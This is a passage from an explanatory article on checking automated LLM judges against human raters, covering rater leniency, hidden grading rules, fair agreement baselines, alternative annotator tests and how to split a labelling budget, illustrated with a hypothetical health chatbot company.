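The correction can even add error to an accurate judge's score. Suppose 15 of the 160 health answers that A passed recommend a dose that a new guideline considers unsafe, and that A's other labels are all correct. The true pass rate is then 145 out of 200, or 72.5%. A judge that applies the new guideline without error passes those 145 answers. But measured against A's labels, it wrongly fails 15 answers, so its sensitivity is 145/160, or 0.906, and its specificity is 1. The corrected pass rate is 0.725 / 0.906, or 80%, which counts the 15 unsafe answers as passes again.

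A judge that had learned the old guideline from A's examples would agree with A on all 200 answers. It would need no correction, and the company would have no sign that anything was wrong.

### How a second rater exposes a hidden rule

Two university teachers, Challen and Zilles, discovered a hidden difference of this kind when they graded the same exams. Their paper, *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), describes an AI system that examined students through typed conversations. Students in a small course on AI discussed several topics with the system, which gave each attempt one of four grades, from "excellent" to "unsatisfactory". After the course, Challen and Zilles each graded the same ten conversations without seeing the system's grades.

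The two raters gave the same grade to six of the ten conversations and were within one grade of each other on nine. On the remaining conversation, one chose "excellent" and the other chose "needs improvement", two grades lower. They differed partly because one rater averaged the grades for the different parts of the exam, while the other used the grade for the weakest part.

Two graders can agree about every part of a student's work and still give different final grades. Suppose the work is "excellent" on two parts and "needs improvement" on a third. On a scale from 0 ("unsatisfactory") to 3 ("excellent"), a grader who averages the parts gets 2.3, which rounds to "satisfactory", while a grader who goes by the weakest part gives "needs improvement".

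When Challen and Zilles recalculated the grades with one consistent rule, their disagreement fell by half. Most of the remaining disagreement was over how much credit to give a student who needed prompting. The written grading policy already required graders to use the weakest part, but that hadn't been enough to make both of them do so.

If only one of them had graded the conversations, nobody could have seen from the final grades how that person combined the parts. A developer who tuned a judge to those grades might have taught it to average the parts, or wasted time rewriting the criteria for individual parts when the problem was the final step. The evidence is limited because the sample had only ten conversations and deliberately included many on which automated graders had disagreed. The case is still a good example of how a second person can reveal a rule that takes one sentence to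 fix.

A and B may differ in a similar hidden way. Perhaps A passes an answer that is accurate overall even if one warning is weak, while B fails any answer with a weak part. That would explain why A passes many answers in the company's sample that B fails. The company could check this by asking both professionals to grade accuracy, completeness and warnings separately, then applying the same rule to both sets of grades.

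A panel of automated judges is a poor substitute for a second human rater. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used disagreement among five LLM judges to find unclear parts of a rubric, then had a language model rewrite them. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations, neither kind of agreement improved. The judges' disagreement could reveal where the rubric was ambiguous, but not which reading the experts intended.

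### Checks for a company with one main rater

The most useful check is to have a second person label some of the same answers without seeing A's labels or the judge's. Forty answers are enough to notice a fairly common hidden rule, since a rule that changes the verdict on 5% of answers has an 87% chance of affecting at least one of the 40. Both people should write down their reasons. The second person should come from outside A's immediate team, because its members may have picked up the same unwritten rules. Both people may still rely on the same outdated guideline, so medical claims also need checking against a current source.

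Someone other than A should write the final rubric. People who apply their own rubric can fill its gaps from memory without noticing. In the chat-exam study, the person who wrote the rubrics was the stricter grader, although with only two graders this may just reflect their personalities. A separate author would slow the revisions that criteria drift makes necessary. As a compromise, A could revise the rubric freely during tuning, and a colleague could then rewrite it before the final test. If A can't apply the colleague's version without asking what it means, or gives different labels when using it, some of A's rules were missing from the text.

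The developer should include equal numbers of passing and failing examples in the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend averaging results over at least four different sets of examples. Balanced examples prevented the jump in acceptance in their study, but the judge's verdicts still differed from the human consensus on roughly 30% to 41% of the answers, so balancing doesn't replace a comparison with human labels. The company could also run an experiment that Ahmad and colleagues didn't. It would replace A's examples with the same number from B, keep the same balance of passes and failures, and score the same answers again. If the pass rate changes by more than it does between different sets of A's examples, the rater's standard is probably reaching the judge through the prompt.

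Finally, the company should report whose labels it used to correct the pass rate. For example, it could say that the judge passed 76% of answers, and that the corrected rate is 80% by A's standard and 65% by B's. If only A labelled the sample, it could say "80% by the standard of one clinician, who also wrote the rubric". This matters most when the company compares results over time. If B replaced A between two versions of the chatbot, the corrected pass rate could fall by 15 points without any change in the answers.

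## Comparing a judge with humans who disagree

Once several people have labelled the same answers, the company can check whether its judge agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. Papers on automated judges often report this level of agreement and conclude that the judge "matches human agreement". This conclusion can be wrong even if every figure behind it is correct, because researchers often measure the two kinds of agreement differently. They compare the judge with a consensus label, in which several people's slips have partly cancelled out, but they compare each person with one other person, whose labels still contain all of that person's slips.

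### A judge that only seems to match people

Suppose four professionals label every health answer. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two of them agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. The majority of any three is right 89.6% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with that majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or 73.8%, of the answers. Comparing these two agreement rates makes the judge look almost six points better than the professionals, although it is equally accurate.

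| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One professional with another | 68.0% |
| One professional with the majority of the other three | 73.8% |
| Judge that is right 80% of the time, with a majority of three | 73.8% |
| Judge that is right 75% of the time, with a majority of three | 69.8% |

The judge in the last row is worse than any of the professionals, but a paper that compared its 69.8% with their 68% would report that it matched them. The fair baseline is in the second row, where one held-out professional is compared with the majority of the others, just as the judge is compared with a majority.

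The same problem affects scores on a scale. If two raters' scores correlate at r, one rater's scores correlate with the average of k other raters at:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If any two raters correlate at 0.5, one rater should correlate with the average of six others at about 0.65. A judge that correlated with that average at only 0.5 would be clearly worse than a person, though it would seem as good because two people also correlate at 0.5.

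### Three software benchmarks, re-analysed

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied the fairer baseline to three published studies of automated judges in software engineering. In one of them, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores correlated with the average of six people's scores about as well as any two of those people's scores typically correlated with each other, and took this as a sign of comparable performance.

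The first benchmark has 1,163 short summaries of computer code, each rated by three people. The second has 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, and six people rated each one on how well it explained what had changed and why. The third has 124 pieces of code that nine computer science students rated for readability. For each benchmark, He and colleagues used the scores of the judge that the original study had found best, which was GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for code readability.

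They held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others' scores. They then compared the judge's scores with the median of the whole panel's scores. The table gives the results as Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the rest | Judge with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
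| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Under the usual comparison, between the first and last columns, the judge beats people at rating explanations of why the code changed and at rating readability. Against the held-out rater, it loses all nine comparisons. Two of those losses are weak evidence, since the gap is only 0.03 for "why" and isn't statistically significant for readability. The judge's panel also has one more member than the held-out rater's, which probably helps the judge slightly because a larger panel gives a steadier median.

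He and colleagues also compared the judge with one rater at a time, which avoids medians. The raters again agreed with each other more than with the judge on all nine, and the difference was statistically clear for all except readability.

### Apparent wins on contested items

A judge can look much better than people if researchers examine only the items on which people disagreed. On the 50 health answers that A and B labelled differently, their agreement with each other is 0% by definition, while any judge, even a coin toss, averages 50% agreement across the two.

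He and colleagues sorted the items in each benchmark by how closely the raters agreed. A summary counted as contested if all three raters gave different scores, and a commit message did if its highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points. Between 3% and 12% of the summaries were contested, depending on the criterion and programming language, as were 45% to 50% of the commit messages.

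For the content of contested Python summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the panel was 0.41, while a held-out rater's was −0.02. The fairer baseline doesn't remove this lead, because the summaries were selected for the raters' disagreement. To see how much the selection mattered, He and colleagues treated one of the three human raters as the judge and used the other two to determine which summaries were contested. The human "judge" also appeared to beat the humans, by 0.39 on Python summaries and 0.48 on Java ones. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.30 and 0.26.

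The commit messages had six raters, which allowed a cleaner test. On contested explanations of "why", GPT-4's agreement with the panel was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the raters. But GPT-4 was compared with the panel's median, while the raters were compared with each other as individuals. A held-out rater compared with the median reached 0.57, so most of GPT-4's apparent lead came from this difference in method. He and colleagues then split the six raters into two groups of three, using one group to pick the contested messages and the other to score them. Averaged over all 20 possible choices of the first group, GPT-4's lead was 0.03. GPT-4 seems to be about as good as a person at this task, even on contested messages, but there is no good evidence that it is better.

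Selecting items by rater agreement can also inflate the human score. If researchers examine only unanimous items, a held-out rater always scores 1.00, the maximum, because that rater's own vote helped select the items. When He and colleagues let only the other five raters decide which commit messages were unanimous, the held-out rater's score fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the held-out rater. The figures for all items are the safest basis for comparison because they include every item regardless of how the raters voted.

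### Newer judges and a single score

He and colleagues repeated the tests with three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and with two methods that combine ratings from several AI agents. Each newer judge agreed with the panels better than the original judges did on at most four of the nine comparisons. Opus 4.8, for instance, did better than GPT-4 on what had changed in a commit (0.54 against 0.41) but worse on why (0.60 against 0.75).

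The newer models may have done worse for reasons other than a weaker understanding of code. They were given prompts from the original studies, which had worked well for the older judges but may not suit the newer ones. A consistent difference in strictness could also have lowered alpha, as with the three psychiatrists. On the conciseness of Java summaries, alpha was −0.01 for GPT-5.5 and 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo, but alpha alone doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 ranked the summaries differently or just used another part of the scale.

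On readability, the two multi-agent methods scored higher than a held-out human rater (0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40), but neither difference was statistically significant in the main analysis.

For researchers who need one number per judge, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is 0 for a judge that draws scores at random from those the raters gave, and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to one another:

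score = sum of w × (random distance − judge's distance) / sum of w × (random distance − human distance)

"Distance" is the average difference from the raters' scores on an item. The weight w is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if negative, so items on which the raters agree count for more.

In their worked example, three people score three items from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common in the benchmark as a whole. They give the first item 5, 5 and 5, the second 4, 4 and 3, and the third 1, 3 and 5. The items' weights are 2, 0.67 and 0, so the third item does not affect the judge's result. A judge that gives the first two items a 4 gets a result of 0.60, meaning it closes 60% of the gap between random scoring and human agreement.

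On the real commit messages, the contested half of the "why" ratings received only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes the score less sensitive to noise, but a company that cares most about borderline answers would learn little about them from the score. A score above 1 shows that a judge is closer to the raters than they are to one another, but it doesn't prove that the judge is better than people.

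### Accuracy rises with human consensus

Even without a human baseline, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how many contested items are in the sample. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional scriptwriters wrote conversations about everyday tasks such as planning a trip. Language models then proposed the next turn at each point, and five people rated each proposal. The table shows how often a yes-or-no LLM judge agreed with the raters' most common verdict.

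| Raters who agreed | Judge's accuracy | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 47% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 69% |
| All five | 93% | 100% |

The judge's apparent advantage over people in the first two rows is the selection effect again, because the rows are defined by how many raters agreed. The columns also aren't directly comparable, because the judge had two options and the raters must have had at least three for two of five to be the largest group.

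Subasic and colleagues take the rise in accuracy as evidence that human disagreement measures how difficult an item is. That is plausible, but less reliable labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge is right 93% of the time on every item. If the raters' most common verdict is always right, the judge scores 93%. If that verdict is right only 80% of the time, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters', the judge scores 0.93 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.2, or about 76%, even though it is just as accurate as before.

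Only about a quarter of the items had full agreement. A developer who threw out the rest as "unclear" could report 93% accuracy for a judge that will mostly be used on items without full agreement. The company should report accuracy separately for unanimous and contested answers, along with the number of each.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons sets a threshold for how closely a judge must match people before a company can use it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents the rest of a panel about as well as the panel's own members do.

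Suppose A, B and C have each labelled 100 health answers. The test first sets A's labels aside. For each answer, it calculates the share of the remaining raters, B and C, who agree with the judge and the share who agree with A. Whichever has the higher share is closer to B and C on that answer. If the judge is closer on 8 answers, A is closer on 12, and they tie on 80, the ties count for both. The judge therefore does at least as well as A on 88% of the answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 92%.

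The judge is four points behind, but it is also much cheaper than A. The test therefore includes a cost allowance, called epsilon, which is how far behind a judge may be and still count as an acceptable replacement. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. A statistical test then checks whether the judge's true shortfall is smaller than the allowance:

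t = (shortfall − epsilon) / standard error

The standard error in this example is about 0.045. With an allowance of 0.2, t is (0.04 − 0.2) / 0.045, or about −3.6, and the judge wins against A. With an allowance of 0.1, t is about −1.3, which isn't significant, so the judge doesn't win. The company would have to choose the allowance before looking at the results.

The test repeats this for B and C, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge's winning rate is the share of raters it wins against, and it passes if that rate is at least 0.5. In the example, it would need to win against at least two of the three raters. The judge can count as winning against A even if A was closer to the panel more often.

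Calderon and colleagues ask for at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. In their experiments, they usually needed fewer than 100 items with an allowance of 0.2, and typically 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1. They tested six models that are now old, including GPT-4o, on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the ten sets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. The results often depended on what the judge was rating. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

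No model passed the test on labels from MT-Bench, the benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Calderon and colleagues used a different model and only 120 comparisons, with about two raters for each, so some failures may reflect a lack of data. Failing the test doesn't show that a judge is bad, only that there wasn't enough evidence that it is good enough.

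A company could also pass too easily by choosing careless raters, since a judge can outperform them. Calderon and colleagues therefore tell researchers to report how well the raters agree and to use an allowance below 0.1 if agreement is low.

### When different people label different items

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with each rater separately, so every rater has to label a fair number of items. That is hard to arrange if many experts each have time for only a few answers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that requires at least three labels per item but no record of who gave them.

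The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this many times on random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the results rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.50, the results must rule out an alpha below 0.45 when the judge's label is included.

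Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 sets of labels for text, images, audio and video. The judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each judge. About 100 items were often enough. One set of images had known correct labels, so they could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, although sorting images into ten categories is a much clearer task than judging medical advice.

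The test is unreliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1, because replacing one noisy label with another makes little difference. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. They also found that a judge that follows the larger of two groups of raters usually passes, while one that follows the smaller group rarely does. A company that wants to represent both groups would have to run the test separately within each.

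### A blind panel and a single expert in German law

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) ran the alternative annotator test against both a panel and a single expert. They collected written solutions to 15 German law exam problems and chose three per problem for human grading: one written by a person unaided, one by a person with AI help, and one by a language model alone. Three reviewers graded each solution out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. The problem's creator also graded each solution, but not blind.

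The blind reviewers' highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. For the solutions by people, the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave almost exactly the same average grade as the reviewers, and its grades correlated with their average at 0.76. For the AI solutions, the correlation was 0.64.

The panel version compared the judge with each of five blind reviewers by how close their grades were to the other reviewers' grades. The single-expert version measured closeness to the problem creator's grade instead. The table gives the judge's winning rate.

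| Reference | Allowance | Solutions by people, with or without AI help | Solutions by AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reviewers | 0.15 | 0.60 (pass) | 0.00 (fail) |
| Problem's creator | 0.20 | 0.60 (pass) | 0.00 (fail) |

The two references led to the same decisions, but the study is too small and too confounded to show that a company could save money by using one expert. The creators wrote both the problems and the model solutions, and the judge had the model solution in its prompt, which could have drawn its grades towards the creator's. The creators also knew which solutions they were grading, and the "single expert" was a different person for different problems.

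The larger allowance for the expert comparison is less of a concern. It makes the test easier for the judge, although Nagl and colleagues call it stricter. However, they report that an allowance of 0.15 would have led to the same single-expert decisions.

The small sample affects every result in the table. Each blind reviewer graded only 14 to 21 of the human solutions and 7 to 11 of the AI solutions, far fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend. Nagl and colleagues give the winning rate of 0.60 a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.95. Some of the failures are equally uncertain. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was closer to the panel than one reviewer was on seven of nine AI solutions, but this still didn't qualify as a win under the test.

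The main judge's failure on AI solutions looks more serious, because it was at least as close to the panel as one of the reviewers was on only 1 of 11 solutions. None of the six judges passed against the blind reviewers on these solutions. A health company should therefore test its judge on the chatbot's own answers, since a good result on answers written by doctors might not carry over.

### What one rater's labels can't test

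Suppose A alone labels the 200 health answers, and the judge matches A on 85% of them. With only A's labels, the company can't tell whether the judge matches A more or less often than a qualified colleague would. In the second month's sample, B matched A on 75% of the health answers, so a judge at 85% would match A more often than B did. On the simpler questions about opening hours, B matched A on 90%, so a judge at 85% would match A less often than B did.

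It also couldn't tell which answers were contested and which were clear. The company might accept the judge's 30 mismatches if they were all on answers that professionals disagree about, but the judge would need fixing if every other professional would label those answers as A did.

The company also couldn't run either replacement test. The alternative annotator test needs at least three raters, and the newer version needs three labels per item. Even the single-expert version needs other people, because it compares how closely the judge and another human agree with the expert. Without the five blind reviewers, Nagl and colleagues couldn't have filled in either row of their table.

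Asking A to relabel some answers would give a partial baseline. If A repeats only 88% of the earlier labels, the company shouldn't expect the judge to match A much more often than that.

A second rater makes a fair comparison possible without a consensus label. In the earlier example, the judge that leaned towards A matched A on 90% of the answers and B on 75%, an average of 82.5%, while A and B matched each other on 75%. Each figure compares two sets of labels, so the company could say that the judge agrees with the professionals more often, on average, than they agree with each other. The company still couldn't tell whether A or B judges differently from most of the profession, but a third rater would begin to show that.

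These comparisons don't measure accuracy, even with more raters. If all the raters rely on the old dosing guideline, a judge that correctly applies the new one could fail the replacement tests because it disagrees with them. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by people and the judge limit every test based on human labels.

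## More raters or more items for the same budget

Suppose the health company can pay for 600 labels. It could have A label 600 answers, have three professionals label the same 200 answers, or have each of the three label a different 200. The plans cost about the same but have different margins of error, and only the second lets the company measure agreement between the professionals.

### The variance of an average score

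Labels vary because some answers are better than others, because some raters are more lenient, and because raters judge particular answers differently. Call these variances I, L and E. If R raters share the work equally and give T labels to N answers, then:

variance of the average score = I / N + L / R + E / T

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding answers shrinks the first term, but only adding raters shrinks the second.

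The company could use 0.0043 for L, which Borgohain and Mariathas estimated for physicians in HealthBench. The values for I (0.10) and E (0.08) are illustrative.

| Plan | I / N | L / R | E / T | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 600 answers | 0.00017 | 0.00430 | 0.00013 | 0.068 |
| Three raters, the same 200 answers | 0.00050 | 0.00143 | 0.00013 | 0.045 |
| Three raters, 200 different answers each | 0.00017 | 0.00143 | 0.00013 | 0.042 |

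With one rater, leniency makes up over 90% of the variance. Even if A labelled an unlimited number of answers, the standard error would fall only to 0.066. Three raters who labelled 20 answers each would give almost the same standard error, 0.067.

New raters also need training. If training one person costs as much as 50 labels, this budget gives the most precise estimate with six raters who label 50 answers each, for a standard error of 0.036.

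All this assumes the company wants to know what professionals in general would say. If it has made A its single authority, A's leniency is part of the standard, the L / R term disappears, and A's 600 labels have a standard error of only 0.017. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on automated ratings of language learners, makes the same distinction for panels of AI models. Treating the panel as fixed gives better reliability figures, but they apply only to that panel's ratings.

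The HealthBench value for L may also be too low for many companies, because it averages each physician's leniency over many criteria. For example, if L were 0.02 for a company with a single criterion, the standard error would be about 0.14 with one rater and more than 0.08 with three.

Differences in rater leniency account for 10% of the total variance in the tutorial's example of human ratings, compared with 2.4% in HealthBench. The tutorial reports a reliability of 0.87 for the average of three raters, but that figure measures consistency and excludes leniency. Leniency alone would give the three raters' overall average a standard error of 0.22 points.

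The company can estimate its own values from a pilot in which several raters label the same answers. It can then project the error of each possible plan, a step statisticians call a D-study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends this approach for automated judges, where another run costs only an API call.

### The cost of having no overlap

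The third plan is the most precise, but no two people label the same answer, so the company can't calculate kappa or tell a lenient rater from one who happened to get better answers. It should at least divide the answers at random.

*Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at IBM. Six language models each explained the same 25 pieces of code in COBOL, an old programming language that few experts still know. Seven experts divided the pieces among themselves without overlap, and each scored all six explanations of each piece they took.

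Two models tied for first place with an average of 5.08 out of 7. The researchers broke the tie by weighting each expert's vote by the number of pieces that expert had scored, and one model won by 0.56 to 0.44. One expert, who had scored ten of the 25 pieces, accounted for 0.40 of the winner's 0.56. Because no two experts scored the same piece, nobody can check whether the others would have agreed about those ten.

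### Ranking two systems

A rater's leniency hardly affects a comparison of two chatbots if the same person labels both, because it cancels out of the difference.

Suppose the company spends its 600 labels comparing two chatbots. Assume the difference between their scores on a question has a variance of 0.12 between questions and a noise variance of 0.12.

| Plan | Standard error of the difference |
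|---|---|
| 300 questions, one rater for both answers | 0.028 |
| 100 questions, three raters for both answers | 0.040 |
| 300 questions, A labels one chatbot and B the other | 0.097 |

More questions are now better than more raters per question. The last plan is much worse because any difference in leniency between A and B looks like a difference between the chatbots.

The first two figures leave out differences in taste. For example, one rater may prefer longer answers and therefore the chatbot that writes them. Such a preference doesn't average out over more questions, so the company should still divide the 300 questions among several people.

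*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a large study of translation, supports this advice. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and three translators rated each system's version of 181 documents. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They counted a ranking as stable if every statistically significant difference in one simulated study pointed the same way in another.

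For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Having the same person rate every system's version of a document also improved stability, roughly doubling it for English–German compared with assigning translations to raters without grouping.

Rankings were more stable when raters had equal workloads for English–German, but when they had very unequal workloads for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the English–Chinese raters, who agreed more than the English–German raters about the overall ranking but less about individual documents. The researchers still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training.

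The study covers only rankings, not how good any one system is, and a stable ranking can still be wrong.

Even a well-designed comparison may be too small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that many comparisons of generative models would need substantially more judgments than researchers typically collect. In the example above, the best plan has a 95% margin of error of almost six percentage points, so it could easily miss a real improvement of three points.

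### Studies that favour more raters per item

Other researchers recommend far more raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated human ratings based on real datasets, such as one of toxic comments. They compared a model that answered just like the human raters with a slightly worse one, and checked how reliably a statistical test detected the difference.

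When each model was scored by how far its average rating was from the human average, a fixed budget was better spent on more raters per item, in some cases as many as 100. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item. But more items worked better when the score was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human average. A small change in an item's average rating always changes the first measure, but it seldom changes which model is closer.

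Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran similar simulations for categorical labels. They looked for the smallest budget at which a test could detect a model whose responses were 30% noise. The table shows that budget and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result. Accuracy compares the model's most common response with the raters' most common label. Total variation compares their full splits, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic".

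| Dataset | Accuracy: labels | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: labels | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

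For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. A majority vote over many responses hides much of the weaker model's noise, which makes the two models harder to tell apart. Total variation needs many raters because a few labels can't show how opinion divides. In a summary of this work, Google Research likewise recommends more items for matching a majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

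### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from what the studies measured. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average score, while the strongest results favoring more raters come from measures that need a good estimate of human opinion on each item. Riley and colleagues also compared one rating with two, while the best number of raters for total variation ranged from 40 to 240. In the hardest version of the *Forest vs Tree* simulations, with only 10% noise, total variation became worse at separating the models as the number of raters rose from one to ten, and improved only after that. A company choosing between one rater and three therefore can't assume that three will provide part of the benefit of 100.

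The simulations also leave out one reason to want more items, which is that a real model's quality can vary by topic. The weaker simulated model has the same share of noise on every item, so a small sample of items can work. At 80 raters per item, 500 labels cover only about six chatbot conversations. A real chatbot might be fine on colds and dangerous on drug interactions, and six conversations could easily include none about drug interactions. Each simulated model also gave as many responses per item as the human panel, so some of the benefit of more raters may have come from the extra model responses.

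Both sets of simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person, which removes the leniency that a rater carries from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real people along with all their labels. The data were 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety.

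When the researchers tracked individual raters, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the average gap between the model's and the raters' label shares. The increase is approximate because they tried no numbers between 40 and 60 or between 80 and 100, and the true optimum could be higher than 100, the most they tried. Using 100 raters gave the clearest result at the smallest successful budget, but that doesn't mean 100 are necessary. For accuracy, the best number was 40 with or without tracking.

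That last figure conflicts with *Forest vs Tree*, where one rater per item was best for accuracy on the same conversations. The gap was there even without tracking, so it must come from other differences between the simulations, such as how they generated labels, and neither number can safely be applied to another project.

On toxic comments, tracking raters left the best number of raters per item for accuracy at one, but raised the necessary budget from 500 labels to 2,500. For the average gap, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

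The datasets behind these simulations mostly contain crowd ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and safety. The toxicity dataset had 17,280 raters. The results are most relevant to matters of opinion, such as whether patients find an answer reassuring, for which a company could recruit many patients. The company can't find 100 obstetricians to read each answer, and it wouldn't need that many to judge whether a dose is safe.

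### Partial overlap

With partial overlap, a company can learn something about how well raters agree without paying to have every item labelled twice. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used it to check a judge that classified how chatbots respond when users challenge them. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. This took 420 sets of labels instead of the 640 needed for full double labelling.

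| | Responses | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and first expert | 320 | 82.2% | 0.67 |
| Second expert and first expert | 100 | 77.5% | 0.58 |

The rows for the judge and the second expert cover different responses, which matters for one of the four questions, whether the chatbot kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. On that question, the judge matched the first expert on 70.9% of all 320 responses, while the second expert matched the first on 69% of the 100 shared responses. On the 69 shared responses where the experts agreed, the judge matched them on only 31 (44.9%). Even if it had matched the first expert on all 31 shared responses where the experts disagreed, it would have scored 62% on the shared set, below the second expert's 69%. The shared responses were evidently harder for the judge than the rest, so a fair comparison would use those 100 for both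 rows.

A company that uses this design should choose the shared items at random and compare the judge and the second expert on them. It can also ask for second opinions on answers that look difficult, but including those answers in the agreement figure would make the experts seem to disagree more than they usually do.

The company can also use the shared items to correct for leniency. Suppose A labels 450 health answers and B labels a random 150 of them, again 600 labels in all. If A passes 80% overall and A's pass rate on the shared answers is 15 points higher than B's, the company can subtract half the gap and report 72.5% as the average of their two standards. With the variances used earlier, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.051, compared with 0.068 for A alone. If A and B disagree as often as they did in the second month's sample, 150 shared answers would only place the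 gap between about 7 and 23 points.

With three raters, overlap barely reduces precision. Each person could label 100 answers alone and share 50 with each of the other two, for a total of 450 different answers and 600 labels. The standard error would be 0.043, compared with 0.042 for three raters with no overlap, and the company would have 150 answers on which to measure agreement. This is the best of these plans for a company that wants an average score and can find three suitable raters.

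### Estimating a rate with the judge's help

An LLM judge can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a pass rate. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having the judge score every output and people label a random sample. The estimate starts from the judge's scores and uses the human labels to correct them.

The saving depends on R², the share of the variance in human labels that the judge's scores explain. Suppose m human labels would be precise enough without a judge. If the judge scores N outputs, the number of human labels needed is:

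n = N / [1 + (N/m − 1) / (1 − R²)]

In the earlier example, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 against A's labels, which gives an R² of 0.43. If the judge scores all 10,000 of the month's answers, about 350 labels from A are as good as 600 without the judge. Against B's labels, the same judge has an R² of 0.08, and the company would need about 557 labels from B.

The company needs at least m(1 − R²) human labels, or 342 for A, however many outputs the judge scores. It also has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, it will collect too few labels.

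It makes sense to collect more human labels for the kinds of output where the judge predicts them less well. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest sample that matches 200 human labels takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is small. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) reports much larger savings over standard methods when some examples are far harder than others.

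These methods treat the human label as correct, so they don't correct for a rater's leniency. With 350 labels from A and the judge's scores, the standard error for professionals in general would still be 0.068. At the training cost assumed earlier, the money saved on 250 labels would pay for five more raters. If all six raters split the 350 labels, the standard error would fall to about 0.035, even if the judge's scores didn't improve precision at all.

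### Finding rare dangerous outputs

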